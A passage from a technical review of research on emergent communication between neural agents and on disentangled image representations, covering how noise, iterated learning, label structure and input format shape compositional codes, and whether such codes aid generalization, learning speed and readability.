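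Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80 percent of the objects and tested them on the rest. The agents made no mistakes on the training objects in any of the three versions of the game, but their results on new objects differed widely between versions.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Does the answerer remember the first round? | Both values right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
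| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

With 64 answer symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. A filled red triangle, for example, could be "14, 31" or "40, 1". Such a code would not help the agents communicate about an object they have never discussed.

The agents developed a non-compositional code, even though twelve answer symbols were enough to give each color, shape and style its own symbol. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate the task, and the answerer used its two replies together as an index for the 16 possible pairs of values, so the second reply could not be interpreted without the first.

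In the last version, Kottur and colleagues cut the answer symbols to four and erased the answerer's memory between rounds. Each question symbol then came to stand for one attribute, and each answer for one value of that attribute. For instance, when the questioner asked about color, the answer "1" always meant blue.

These restrictions rule out almost all other codes. Two answers from four symbols make 16 combinations, exactly the number of value pairs to report, so the answers cannot also vary with the attribute that the task leaves out. Suppose the questioner always asks the same two questions for the same task. Ignoring order, there are three tasks, and each needs its own pair of questions. Three questions form only three pairs, so each question is used for two tasks. If a question is used for both the color and shape task and the shape and style task, its answer cannot depend on style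 or color, so it can only give the shape.

The tasks therefore supply the list of attributes. If the tasks had required three other independent properties with four values each, the same restrictions would have led to questions about those properties. The restrictions also apply only to the training objects. Most errors on new objects came from the answerer giving a wrong value in reply to a sensible question. The test set was also small, at about 13 of the 64 objects.

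### Noise in a game with images

Kuciński and colleagues tested whether noise still favors compositional codes when neural networks learn from images. Their sender sees a rendered object with one of four colors and one of four shapes, and sends two symbols from an alphabet of five. The receiver has one output for color and one for shape, and training rewards each correct output separately. They trained 100 pairs of agents for each setting, using different random seeds.

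Topographic similarity averaged 0.79 without noise and 0.87 when the channel garbled each symbol with probability 0.1. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.76 to 0.82 and 0.84 to 0.90, do not overlap. Positional disentanglement also rose, from 0.57 to 0.69, but accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.89. When the noise probability was 0.2, topographic similarity was back down to 0.80 and accuracy was 0.75.

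Kuciński and colleagues repeated the experiment with many variations. The table gives the highest average topographic similarity for each variation and the lowest noise level that produced it.

| Variation | Topographic similarity without noise | Highest with noise | Noise level | Accuracy without noise, then at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main experiment | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.97, 0.89 |
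| a second set of images | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.95, 0.90 |
| alphabet of four symbols | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.71, 0.65 |
| alphabet of eight symbols | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.98, 0.93 |
| three features, three symbols per message | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.89, 0.81 |
| four features, four symbols per message | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.71, 0.83 |
| channel garbles symbols after the sender picks them | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.97, 0.96 |

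Small changes to the networks, such as adding filters to the sender or a layer to the receiver, did not alter the pattern. The best result, an average of 0.90, came from agents that trained without noise for the first 2,700 updates and with noise of 0.15 after that. The average was 0.85 when the noise began after 200 updates.

The noise-free scores are far above the 0.2 or less expected from a random code, so something other than noise accounts for most of the structure. Noise also helps over a much narrower range than in the theorem, where compositional codes have the advantage up to a noise level of 0.8 for five symbols. The theorem compares finished codes that the receiver knows perfectly, but these agents have to learn a code, and noise can make learning harder.

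Two of the variations show especially well that the benefit of noise depends on how it affects learning, as well as on which code is best. One uses an alphabet of four symbols, which gives as many messages as combinations of color and shape, as the theorem requires. But noise had no clear effect there, because many pairs of agents failed to learn the game properly. In the other, shown in the last row of the table, the channel swaps symbols that the sender has already chosen, whereas in the main experiment it blurs the sender's probabilities before a symbol is drawn. Both methods deliver wrong symbols at random, so the theorem gives little reason to expect different results. But the gain in the last row is within the margin of error, and noise of only 0.015 reduced topographic similarity to 0.63.

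Results also varied between seeds, as they did for the image models of Locatello and colleagues. At a noise level of 0.16, topographic similarity averaged 0.84 over all runs and 0.96 over the 47 runs with an accuracy above 0.9.

### Cutting the images into tiles

The structure may come from the sender's convolutional network, which processes small neighborhoods of pixels and so may pick out shapes easily. To weaken this advantage, Kuciński and colleagues cut each 64-by-64-pixel image into square tiles and shuffled them.

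| Tile width in pixels | Accuracy without noise | Topographic similarity without noise | Highest topographic similarity with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (no shuffling) | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Both accuracy and topographic similarity fell as the tiles got smaller. Kuciński and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network matters but is not the only source of structure, because moderate noise still raised topographic similarity and the more accurate runs scored considerably higher on it.

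The rise for the smallest tiles probably has a different cause. At a noise level of 0.1, accuracy was 0.25, topographic similarity 0.68 and positional disentanglement 0.97. A code that conveys one feature and ignores the other would produce almost exactly these numbers. The receiver would guess the missing feature correctly a quarter of the time. Positional disentanglement would be 1, because the score leaves out any symbol that never changes. Topographic similarity would be about 0.69, because Kuciński and colleagues' version also compares each object with itself. The agents had apparently stopped communicating one feature. It was presumably shape, since shuffling the tiles leaves the colors intact.

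### Scrambling the labels

In another experiment, Kuciński and colleagues kept the same images but randomly reassigned the pairs of labels among the 16 combinations of color and shape, so an orange sphere might get the pair that had belonged to a red cube. Each object still had two labels with four possible values each, but a single value now covered an arbitrary mixture of colors and shapes. They trained the receiver's two outputs on these new labels.

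The agents developed codes that were compositional for the scrambled labels. Topographic similarity, measured against those labels, was 0.59 without noise and 0.87 at a noise level of 0.12. The higher figure matched the best result for color and shape in the main experiment. Accuracy was also about the same as in the main experiment, at 0.97 without noise and 0.89 with it.

This experiment is the most direct test of the permutation argument, because the scrambling is a permutation of the kind in the theorem. The agents received the same images equally often, through the same networks and channel. Only the rewarded features differed. The agents named whichever features the labels listed, whereas they would have kept naming color and shape if the images had determined which features to name.

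Without noise, however, the agents scored 0.79 for color and shape but only 0.59 for the scrambled labels, so something in the images or networks made color and shape easier to encode separately. This bias was too weak to outweigh the effect of the labels, and the difference disappeared at a noise level of 0.12.

Kuciński and colleagues call the receiver's two outputs the strongest bias they studied, but the experiment does not separate the effect of having two outputs from the effect of the labels used to train them. Testing a receiver with a single output for all 16 combinations would have shown how much structure remains when the reward no longer divides objects into two features. None of these agents had to discover features without being told about them, which is what the permutation argument rules out.

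### Combinations missing from training

A person who knows the words for *red*, *green*, *cube* and *sphere* can describe a green sphere without having seen one. To test whether agents could do the same, Kuciński and colleagues trained them with noise of 0.1 and left out four of the 16 combinations of color and shape, one color for each shape. The messages for the missing combinations did not follow the pattern of the others, and all the scores were poor. After the researchers put the missing combinations back, the scores improved quickly, mostly within about 50 updates.

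The codes were thus compositional for the objects in training, but the sender had not learned a rule for new ones. Kuciński and colleagues suggest that learning such a rule may require stronger biases. They also list several limits of the study. All the images were synthetic, nearly all the experiments used two features with four values each, and the agents learned from labels instead of by trial and error. The networks may also contain biases that nobody has identified.

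### Inputs that already separate the features

Many other experiments give the sender a list of attributes instead of an image. A red square might be encoded as a vector with one entry for each color and one for each shape, in which only the entries for red and square are 1. The sender therefore receives the features already separated.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning*, compared this kind of input with two others. In their game, each bag holds up to five objects of type A and up to five of type B, and the receiver has to pick the sender's bag from 15. The sender receives the two counts as separate entries, a picture of the objects, or an unordered collection of the individual objects, which it has to count.

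Codes became more compositional over time when the inputs were separate counts or pictures, but not when they were unordered collections. This happened only in iterated learning, where new agents learn from the previous generation's messages. A single pair of agents did not reach a compositional code with any of the inputs. Guo and colleagues ran each condition only once because training took a long time, but they report little variation in earlier trials.

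They traced the difference to how easily new agents learn each kind of code. Over ten seeds, receivers learned a handmade compositional code fastest when the input was separate counts or pictures. When the input was unordered collections, receivers learned the agents' invented code faster. Whether a compositional code is easier to learn therefore depends on whether the network's input already has the matching parts.

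In *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication*, a master's thesis from the same project, Guo (2019) connected this to the work of Locatello and colleagues and argued that compositional codes depend on disentangled inputs. When the inputs were separate counts of As and Bs, each from 0 to 8, the first letter of a message in the final code gave the number of As and the second gave the number of Bs. The code had a few exceptions, such as using the same message for three As with five Bs and three As with six Bs.

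The thesis also shows how much a score depends on the description of the objects. A handmade code with one symbol per number had a topographic similarity of 1.00 when numbers were treated as either the same or different, but 0.38 when four was treated as closer to three than to one. A code invented by agents scored 0.32 under the first description and 0.60 under the second. It looked unstructured to someone expecting numerals, but it used similar messages for similar quantities.

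### New learners

Codes that are easy to learn have an advantage if they must be passed repeatedly to new learners. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested this with 32 objects in eight colors and four shapes. They kept the same sender but replaced the receiver with an untrained one every 6,000 training steps, using 50 receivers in all.

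Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 when receivers were replaced and fell to 0.51 when they were not. Li and Bowling ran each version 1,000 times, so the difference is reliable but modest, and most codes remained far from compositional. Replacing the receivers one at a time in a group of ten had little effect (about 0.56), while replacing all ten at once again produced 0.59. Losing every trained receiver at once seems to matter more than the variety of receivers.

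Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, replaced both agents in every generation. The new sender learns from examples of its predecessor's messages. The new receiver then learns from the new sender, the two play the game, and the sender's messages become the examples for the next generation. Over ten seeds and 80 generations, topographic similarity was lowest when neither agent was replaced.

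*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) gives a common explanation of iterated learning, which is that each learner sees only part of the language and can reconstruct the rest only if the language is structured. This cannot explain the results of Guo and colleagues, whose learners saw messages for every possible bag. Ren and colleagues found a mechanism that works without missing examples. When a new sender learned a poorly structured code, its messages were at first more structured than the ones it was learning from, and matched them only later. Stopping training early preserves the extra structure, and each generation can add a little more.

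This is probably because a partly trained network reuses what it has learned. After learning a message for a red square, it tends to produce a similar one for a red circle, because both inputs have a 1 in the entry for red. Messages that don't follow this pattern take longer to learn.

This mechanism amplifies a bias already present in the network and its input. The agents in the experiments of Li and Bowling and of Ren and colleagues receive only vectors, and the names of the entries, such as color, play no part in training. If the same entries stood for scrambled features, training would be identical and the codes would become structured around those features. Replacing learners can make a code better fit the input format, which the experimenter chose.

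Kuciński and colleagues point out that replacing an agent also introduces noise into learning, so they asked whether noise alone might be enough for a compositional language to develop.

### Single concepts before combinations

Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2025), in *CTD*, obtained nearly perfect compositional codes by teaching the concepts first. In the first stage, the sender sees several objects that share exactly one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and has to convey that property. It chooses its word from a codebook, a learned list of vectors. In the second stage, the sender describes objects with several words from the same codebook. The test uses combinations absent from training.

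The table compares agents with and without the first stage. Concept match measures how well the words correspond to the researchers' concepts under the best pairing. All figures are averages over five seeds.

| Data | Accuracy without first stage | Accuracy with first stage | Concept match without first stage | Concept match with first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vectors listing five attributes | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
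| images of colored shapes | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| QR codes containing five attributes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Besides the codebook, the first stage needed at least two objects at a time. When Carmeli and colleagues showed the sender only one, the compositionality scores for the attribute vectors dropped almost to chance, because a single blue circle doesn't determine whether the word should mean *blue* or *circle*.

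Unlike the agents of Kuciński and colleagues, these agents could often describe new combinations without further training. After only the first stage, accuracy on combinations was 1.00 for the attribute vectors, 0.81 for colored shapes and 0.89 for digits. Results were weaker for photographs of everyday scenes. With QR codes, agents did well on new combinations without using words for the concepts, so high accuracy does not require a code that matches the researchers' list.

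Grouping objects that share one property is a form of weak supervision, much like the pairs of pictures that help image models, because it shows the agents which features count. If the researchers had grouped red squares with green circles, the agents would presumably have learned a word for that category instead. Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a basic set of concepts, and they leave it to future work to have the sender find one without supervision. They also matched the codebook size to the number of concepts and the message length to the number of concepts per description, which gives the agents further information about the intended code.

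### Players trained on human language

Since 2024, researchers have also had large language models play signaling games. These models have a bias that agents trained from scratch lack, because they learned from human text. People often write about colors and shapes separately, and they have no word for being either a red square or a green circle. A language model inventing names for colored shapes therefore starts with a strong hint about which features people would choose. If the experimenter describes the objects in words, the description already lists those features.

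*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models* reports that the earliest study with frozen models, whose weights do not change during the game, used one Llama-3-70B model as both sender and receiver. Two copies of one model have the same preferences and the same knowledge of human language, so they may settle on a convention that both already favor, with little need to work it out through play.

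Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, compared games between people, games between language models and games that paired a person with a model. According to the summary in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), usable vocabularies developed in all three cases, but games between a person and a model produced conventions closer to human ones. Since the presence of a person made this difference, training on human text evidently does not make a model's preferences fully human. The 2026 paper also cites work in which models that process images developed efficient conventions over repeated games only when training rewarded both success and short messages. Their training on human language had not given them a strong enough preference for brevity.

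A version of the scrambled-label experiment could measure the bias toward familiar features. Researchers could ask two language models to communicate randomly reshuffled labels and count how many more rounds the models need than they need for color and shape. Agents without training on human language would provide the baseline.

The benchmark in *Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) excludes this bias by barring any model trained on human language or mathematics. It is a game about quantities of objects in a grid. The sender describes a picture in at most eight characters, using only A, B, C, 0, 1, 2, + and \*, and the receiver chooses among four pictures. The final test includes objects and quantities that the players have not seen before.

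Ten pairs of people chose the right picture 87 percent of the time in that test, while the best network trained from scratch reached 72 percent. The people had advantages besides a better ability to invent a language. They kept notebooks, at least one member of each pair had a technical background, and they already knew what digits and plus signs usually mean. Cooper and Cooper chose the eight characters partly to help the people, but the characters were all arbitrary symbols to the networks.

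## Whether disentangled or compositional codes help with later tasks

Researchers have expected three benefits from codes with one coordinate per factor or one symbol per feature, and they sometimes cite evidence for one benefit as if it supported another. The first is generalization. For example, a network may be able to handle a green sphere after seeing only green cubes and red spheres. The second is ease of learning, since a classifier or a new receiver would need fewer examples or less training to use the code. The third is readability, which means a person can tell what a coordinate or symbol stands for by looking at it.

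### Learning from few labeled images

Locatello and colleagues tested how easily classifiers could learn from the codes of the image models in their 2019 study. They trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees to recover the true factors from each model's code, then divided the average accuracy with 100 labeled examples by the average accuracy with 10,000. If a code is easy to learn from, this ratio should be close to 1, because the other 9,900 examples add little.

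Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They tended to allow higher accuracy on every version of dSprites, but this link was weaker for Shapes3D and slight or absent for the other datasets. Even for dSprites the reason is unclear, because some of the scores may also rise when a code contains more information about the factors.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure because it can be higher for a less accurate code. A code that gives 45 percent accuracy with 100 examples and 50 percent with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.9, while one that gives 72 and 90 percent has a ratio of 0.8, although it is more accurate at both sizes.

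Locatello and colleagues also advised caution because their models had not reliably separated the factors. The study therefore had few good examples of disentanglement to test. They thought models trained with some labels might give a different result.

How much entanglement matters also depends on the classifier. Logistic regression uses weighted sums of the coordinates, so it works as well on a rotated code as on the original. But no weighted sum can recover color from the entangled encoding of the four colored shapes, where green objects have the codes (0, 1) and (1, 0) and red objects have (0, 0) and (1, 1). Trees can handle both cases, but they split on one coordinate at a time, so even a rotated code is harder for them than the original.

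A more demanding task gave a more favorable result. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues used puzzles modeled on a common type of intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the network chooses the missing picture from six candidates. One to three factors stay constant within each row. For example, if the objects in each row share a color, the answer must match the color of the other two objects in its row.

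Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 VAEs with the same six methods as the 2019 study, then trained ten reasoning networks on the codes of each VAE. Early in training, the reasoning networks did better with codes that had high BetaVAE or FactorVAE scores. The correlation was slightly weaker for DCI Disentanglement and relatively weak for MIG and SAP. They suggest that BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlate more strongly because the puzzles require comparing pictures to see which factors they share, and these two scores measure something close to that.

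By the end of training, the correlation had mostly disappeared, and the VAE's reconstruction error mattered more. A network can learn to use an entangled code with enough training, but it cannot recover information missing from the code.

In this experiment, "few examples" can mean as many as 640,000 puzzles, because the networks saw 32 new puzzles at every step and the advantage was clearest during the first 20,000 steps. The result therefore shows an advantage in training speed when examples are unlimited, which does not conflict with the 2019 result for 100 labels.

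*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the puzzle experiment on Shapes3D with models that had learned from pairs of pictures. Models with a lower training loss again helped the reasoning network learn faster, but only when it had seen relatively few puzzles. This loss is useful for choosing a model because it can be computed from the pairs without knowing the true factors.

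### Drawing unseen combinations

Generalization has proved harder to achieve. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs to reconstruct images from dSprites and Shapes3D, leaving some combinations of factors out of the training data.

| What the training images left out | Example from dSprites | Could the models reconstruct it? |
|---|---|---|
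| one narrow combination of all the factors | ellipses of certain sizes and angles in the bottom-right corner | yes |
| every image that combined certain values of two factors | squares in the right half of the image | no |
| part of the range of one factor | any shape in the right half of the image | no |

More disentangled models passed the same tests as less disentangled ones. Montero and colleagues think that the models filled the narrow gap by relying on similar training images, which an entangled model can do just as well. The last test required the models to handle unfamiliar values, since their training images had nothing in the right half.

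The models failed in different ways. When the task was to draw a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

To test whether poor disentanglement caused the failure, Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factors as its input. This decoder had a lower average error but still could not draw the missing squares. They also trained a network to change one named property of an image to match a second image, which required it to handle factors separately. The network learned highly disentangled codes. Its loss on the missing combinations was no higher than in training when the set of missing combinations was narrow, but when the set was broad, its loss was 346, compared with 50 in training.

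*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traced this kind of failure through the layers of a network. The network receives a horizontal and a vertical position, encoded separately, and has to draw a single blurred spot at that position. The training positions formed a square ring, so training covered every horizontal and every vertical position but never included a spot in the middle.

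Asked for a spot in the middle, the network drew several. It had apparently memorized the training images and was superimposing those with the right horizontal position on those with the right vertical position. Liang and colleagues also measured how each layer responded to small changes in the two inputs, using

$$1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}| + |g_{yy}|},$$

where $g = J^{T}J$ and $J$ contains the layer's partial derivatives. The score is 1 when the two inputs change the layer's activity in perpendicular directions. It fell from layer to layer, so the network was mixing positions that it had received separately.

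The training images did not rule this out, because many decoders can draw all the spots in the ring and still differ in what they draw in the middle. The decoder therefore needs its own bias toward treating the two positions separately. When Liang and colleagues added this bias by changing the architecture or using specially chosen training images, the network could draw the missing spots after training on relatively little data. The successful networks had to turn each position into a pattern in pixel space, instead of keeping it only as an abstract number.

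Researchers have also tried models that represent a scene as a set of objects. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested one such model, Slot Attention, on held-out combinations like those of Montero and colleagues, such as one shape in half of its colors. After training on a new data set, the model could reconstruct shapes it had not seen.

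These failures show that disentanglement is not sufficient for generalization, but something like it may still be necessary. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that if a model can perfectly identify the factors of images that combine them in ways never seen in training, its code for an image must be a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. Turning a square into a circle then changes the code in the same way whatever the color. The entangled encoding of the four objects lacks this structure, because the change adds (1, 1) to the code of the red square but (1, −1) to that of the green one.

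This requirement is weaker than one factor per coordinate, because a rotated copy of a disentangled code also meets it. The 2026 paper cites related evidence from a 2024 study of CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Models with more disentangled representations were more accurate on unfamiliar pairings of objects and attributes. This result is a correlation, so other differences between the models could also explain it.

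### Messages for unseen combinations

Agents that invent a language can generalize without a compositional code. Chaabouni and colleagues trained their agents on 90 percent of the possible objects and tested them on the rest, which combined familiar attribute values in new ways. The agents generalized almost perfectly when the world had enough possible objects. Across settings, the rank correlation between the number of possible objects and accuracy on new ones was 0.86. This suggests that the failures of Kottur and colleagues' agents may have been due more to their small world of 64 objects than to their code.

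Chaabouni and colleagues found that a language's compositionality rarely predicted its accuracy on new objects. They compared this accuracy with three compositionality scores in 141 settings, each a combination of world size and message format. At least one of the correlations was statistically significant in only 4 settings. In one setting, with two attributes of 100 values each, languages with over 98 percent accuracy on new objects had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

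One of those languages shows how a partly entangled code can generalize. Its messages had three symbols. The third symbol alone let the receiver identify the first attribute 89 percent of the time, and the second symbol alone let it identify the second attribute 68 percent of the time. The first symbol was almost useless by itself, but adding it to either of the others raised accuracy on the corresponding attribute to 100 percent. It helped resolve the ambiguity the other symbols left, much as context does for an ambiguous English word.

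Chaabouni and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a strongly compositional code is enough for generalization. Among languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90 percent had an accuracy above 0.80 on new objects. Among those with topographic similarity above 0.5, only 11 percent did. These percentages combine results from worlds and message formats of different sizes, so they may partly reflect those differences.

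In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) found a modest advantage for compositional codes. The experiment trained agents to describe videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing. Two senders each watched a different ball, and a receiver had to say which ball was more elastic and which had more friction. Each property had five levels, and training left out five of the 25 combinations.

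With two-symbol messages and five letters, 43 of 80 runs produced a compositional code. These runs averaged 79.3 percent accuracy on the missing combinations, compared with 75.9 percent for the others. The correlation between positional disentanglement and accuracy was 0.43. When each message was a single symbol with 25 possible values, which rules out a compositional code, accuracy was 71.2 percent.

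The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Kaszyński's agents had exactly as many messages as combinations, and few combinations to learn from. Chaabouni and colleagues used larger worlds, where agents needed several times more messages than objects to learn the game at all. Perhaps separate symbols help most when examples and messages are scarce, but neither study varied both conditions.

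In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026), agents that communicated the number of dots in a picture used a separate, arbitrary signal for each number and failed to generalize to numbers they had not seen. The paper suggests that the arbitrary signals and the failure to generalize may be related. This is plausible, since a receiver can't work out what a new signal means if it has no familiar parts. But the experiment had no compositional language for comparison.

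### Teaching a code to new learners

Compositional codes had a much clearer advantage when Chaabouni and colleagues taught existing languages to new receivers. They chose pairs of agents that had generalized well, kept each sender fixed, and trained new receivers to understand it. Li and Bowling had already shown that a handmade compositional language was easier to learn, and this experiment extended the result to languages agents had invented.

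The rank correlation between positional disentanglement and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design, 0.71 for receivers with a tenth as many hidden units, and 0.35 for a different type of network. More compositional languages also helped the new receivers generalize, with correlations of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.50 respectively.

How well a code generalizes depends partly on the agents that use it. The original receivers had developed together with their senders and could generalize with codes that new receivers had difficulty with. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that compositionality may arise by chance and then persist because compositional languages are easier to pass on. This fits the experiments in which replacing receivers made languages somewhat more compositional.

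### Codes matched to the task

Even ease of learning depends on what the learner has to do. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, demonstrated this with languages that they wrote themselves. Their objects had two attributes, $i_1$ and $i_2$, each with 31 values. The compositional language simply sends the two values. The entangled language sends

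$$m_1 = i_1 - i_2 \quad\text{and}\quad m_2 = i_1 + i_2,$$

with totals wrapping around at 31. An object with the values 5 and 3 becomes the message 2, 8. Neither symbol gives either attribute by itself, but together they determine both.

Kharitonov and Baroni trained receivers on three tasks with each language and tested them on a held-out fifth of the objects. The table shows how many passes through the training data the receivers needed to make no mistakes, followed by their accuracy on the held-out objects. These receivers were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network; another type gave the same pattern.

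| Task | Compositional language | Entangled language |
|---|---|---|
| report the two attributes | 5.3 passes, 97% | 20.1 passes, 8% |
| report their difference and sum | 20.1 passes, 6% | 5.5 passes, 97% |
| report two other mixtures of the attributes | 30.0 passes, 0% | 26.6 passes, 0% |

The compositional language is much better for reporting the attributes, and the entangled language is better by the same amount for reporting their difference and sum. Each language works well when each part of the answer can be read from a single symbol. As in the permutation argument, the result depends on which features are listed, and here the task determines them.

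In another experiment, the sender used two coordinates to describe points inside a circle, and the receiver had to reproduce the points. Rotating the coordinate axes by 45 degrees made each symbol depend equally on both original coordinates. Receivers learned the rotated language about as quickly as the original and generalized about as well. Kharitonov and Baroni attribute this to the receiver's last layer, which computes weighted sums and can easily undo a rotation. Wrapped sums are much harder for such a layer to undo, which is why entanglement mattered only in the experiment that used them.

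They suggest that researchers might aim directly for fast learning, easy transmission and generalization instead of compositionality. The argument is strong when the task is known. When it isn't, a designer has to guess which features later tasks will need, and that uncertainty was the original reason for separating features. If most tasks depend on color and shape, a code with separate symbols for color and shape will usually help, even though it has no advantage in general.

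### Comparing disentangled features with an emergent language

Most studies test either image representations or emergent languages, so their results are hard to compare. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, trained models of both kinds on the same images and reconstruction task, using similar networks. They compared β-VAE and β-TCVAE with a sender and receiver that had to reconstruct each image from a message of up to about ten symbols.

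Xu and colleagues trained all the models without labels on 10 percent of the images from either dSprites or MPI3D, a set of robot arm photographs. They then froze each model and trained simple classifiers to predict the true factors, usually with 500 labeled images. The test images contained new combinations of factor values seen in training.

The classifiers could use a model's features from just before, at, or just after the bottleneck. The bottleneck contains the coordinates for the VAE and the message for the agents. The table shows the results of linear classifiers on new dSprites combinations. The first number is the accuracy for categories, and the second is $R^2$ for quantities, where 1 is perfect.

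| Where the classifier reads the features | VAE | Emergent language |
|---|---|---|
| before the bottleneck | 84.3%, 0.84 | 90.6%, 0.85 |
| at the bottleneck | 71.0%, 0.63 | 38.8%, 0.10 |
| after the bottleneck | 97.9%, 0.74 | 99.9%, 0.98 |

The best features came from the emergent language after the receiver had processed the message. The raw messages were the worst, which is unsurprising because a linear classifier can't easily interpret a sequence of symbols. Decision trees did better than the linear classifier on raw messages but reached only 55 percent. The agents' advantage over the VAEs grew when the models had fewer unlabeled images to learn from.

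However, the VAE in the table has β set to zero, which removes any pressure toward independent coordinates, so this was not a comparison with well-disentangled codes. Xu and colleagues chose this setting because it generally gave the best results, and raising β made generalization worse. The methods designed to produce disentangled codes did not do very well on this test. But a linear classifier given the true factors instead of learned features predicted new combinations perfectly, so a truly disentangled code would have done very well.

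The perfect score with true factors is compatible with the failure of Montero and colleagues' decoder on the same kind of input, because the tasks differ. A classifier can read shape from its own coordinate and ignore the others, while a decoder has to combine every coordinate into an image.

Much of what the study measured was also ease of learning. Xu and colleagues tested the models on both the new combinations and unlabeled images from the models' own training set, and the results were nearly the same. Decision trees using the VAE's coordinates were 99 percent accurate on the labeled images, 77 percent on the unlabeled training images and 76 percent on the new combinations. The difficulty was learning from few labels, and it hardly mattered whether the VAE had seen the combination before. The team chose the held-out combinations at random, so most probably had close neighbors in the training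 set, as in the easiest test of Montero and colleagues.

A person could design a simple code for the robot photographs, in which seven symbols with 100 possible values each name every factor in a fixed order. The agents succeeded without finding this code, and they generally did better with longer messages or more symbols. Features became worse when Xu and colleagues fixed the message length, and worse still when they made the sender always choose its most likely symbol. The emergent language's advantage may therefore come more from discrete, varied messages than from compositionality.

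### Why the scores predict generalization poorly

Xu and colleagues found no positive correlation between disentanglement scores and generalization on dSprites. On the robot photographs, they found at most a weak positive correlation, for DCI. Topographic similarity did not correlate strongly with generalization for the emergent languages either.

*Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations* (Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker, 2023) examined these relationships during training. The agents talked about 250 images of objects with five shapes, five colors and ten viewpoints, and training left out two colors for each shape. Denamganaï and colleagues regularly measured the disentanglement of the agents' image features, the compositionality of their language and their accuracy on the missing combinations. Some correlations were statistically significant, but they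 changed from positive to negative during training. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

They also gave some agents a ready-made compositional language, but the listeners still did worse on the missing combinations than on the training images. This seems to conflict with Chaabouni and colleagues' conclusion that a strongly compositional code is enough for generalization, though the agents in Chaabouni's study received lists of attributes instead of images and had developed their language themselves.

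One weakness of positional disentanglement, as Denamganaï and colleagues point out, is that it averages over symbols. It therefore gives a perfect score to a language whose only informative symbol names the shape, with no symbol for color. A similar problem apparently arose with the shuffled image tiles of Kuciński and colleagues. Denamganaï and colleagues propose a version that averages over features, as MIG does, and it gives the language without color a score of 0.5 for the four colored shapes.

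The new version also penalizes repetition. A language that names the color twice and the shape once gets 0.5 too, because two symbols carry the same information about color. Denamganaï and colleagues recommend using both scores together, but that wouldn't distinguish these two languages, which both get 1 on the original score and 0.5 on the new one. A receiver could identify every object using the language that repeats color, but would have to guess the color when using the other.

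Scores can also miss regularities they were not designed to detect. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that emergent languages contain a lot of variation, which keeps common measures from detecting their compositionality. English has such variation too. *Sofa* and *couch* name the same thing, but a score based on one word per meaning would count the second word as irregular.

The same work found a strong correlation between a language's regularity and generalization early in training, but the correlation disappeared once the language was regular enough to generalize reliably. This could help explain why Chaabouni and colleagues found so little correlation within settings, since they measured only runs with near-perfect accuracy on the training objects. It might also explain some of the changes that Denamganaï and colleagues saw, but not the negative correlations.

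Generalization also depends on the network that uses the code, which even a better score for the code would not measure. The decoders of Montero and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues failed to generalize even with perfectly disentangled inputs, while the original receivers of Chaabouni and colleagues generalized with entangled messages. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing generalization directly when it is the goal.

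### Readability for people

Readability has been tested less than the other two benefits. Locatello and colleagues left interpretability out of their downstream experiments but called it one of the more promising benefits to investigate. Chaabouni and colleagues say compositional codes are certainly easier for humans to read, citing their own difficulty in analyzing entangled languages.

A disentangled code is probably easy for people to interpret if its coordinates match familiar properties. But most people would struggle to name a coordinate that separates red squares and green circles from the other objects, even if it were one of the true factors.

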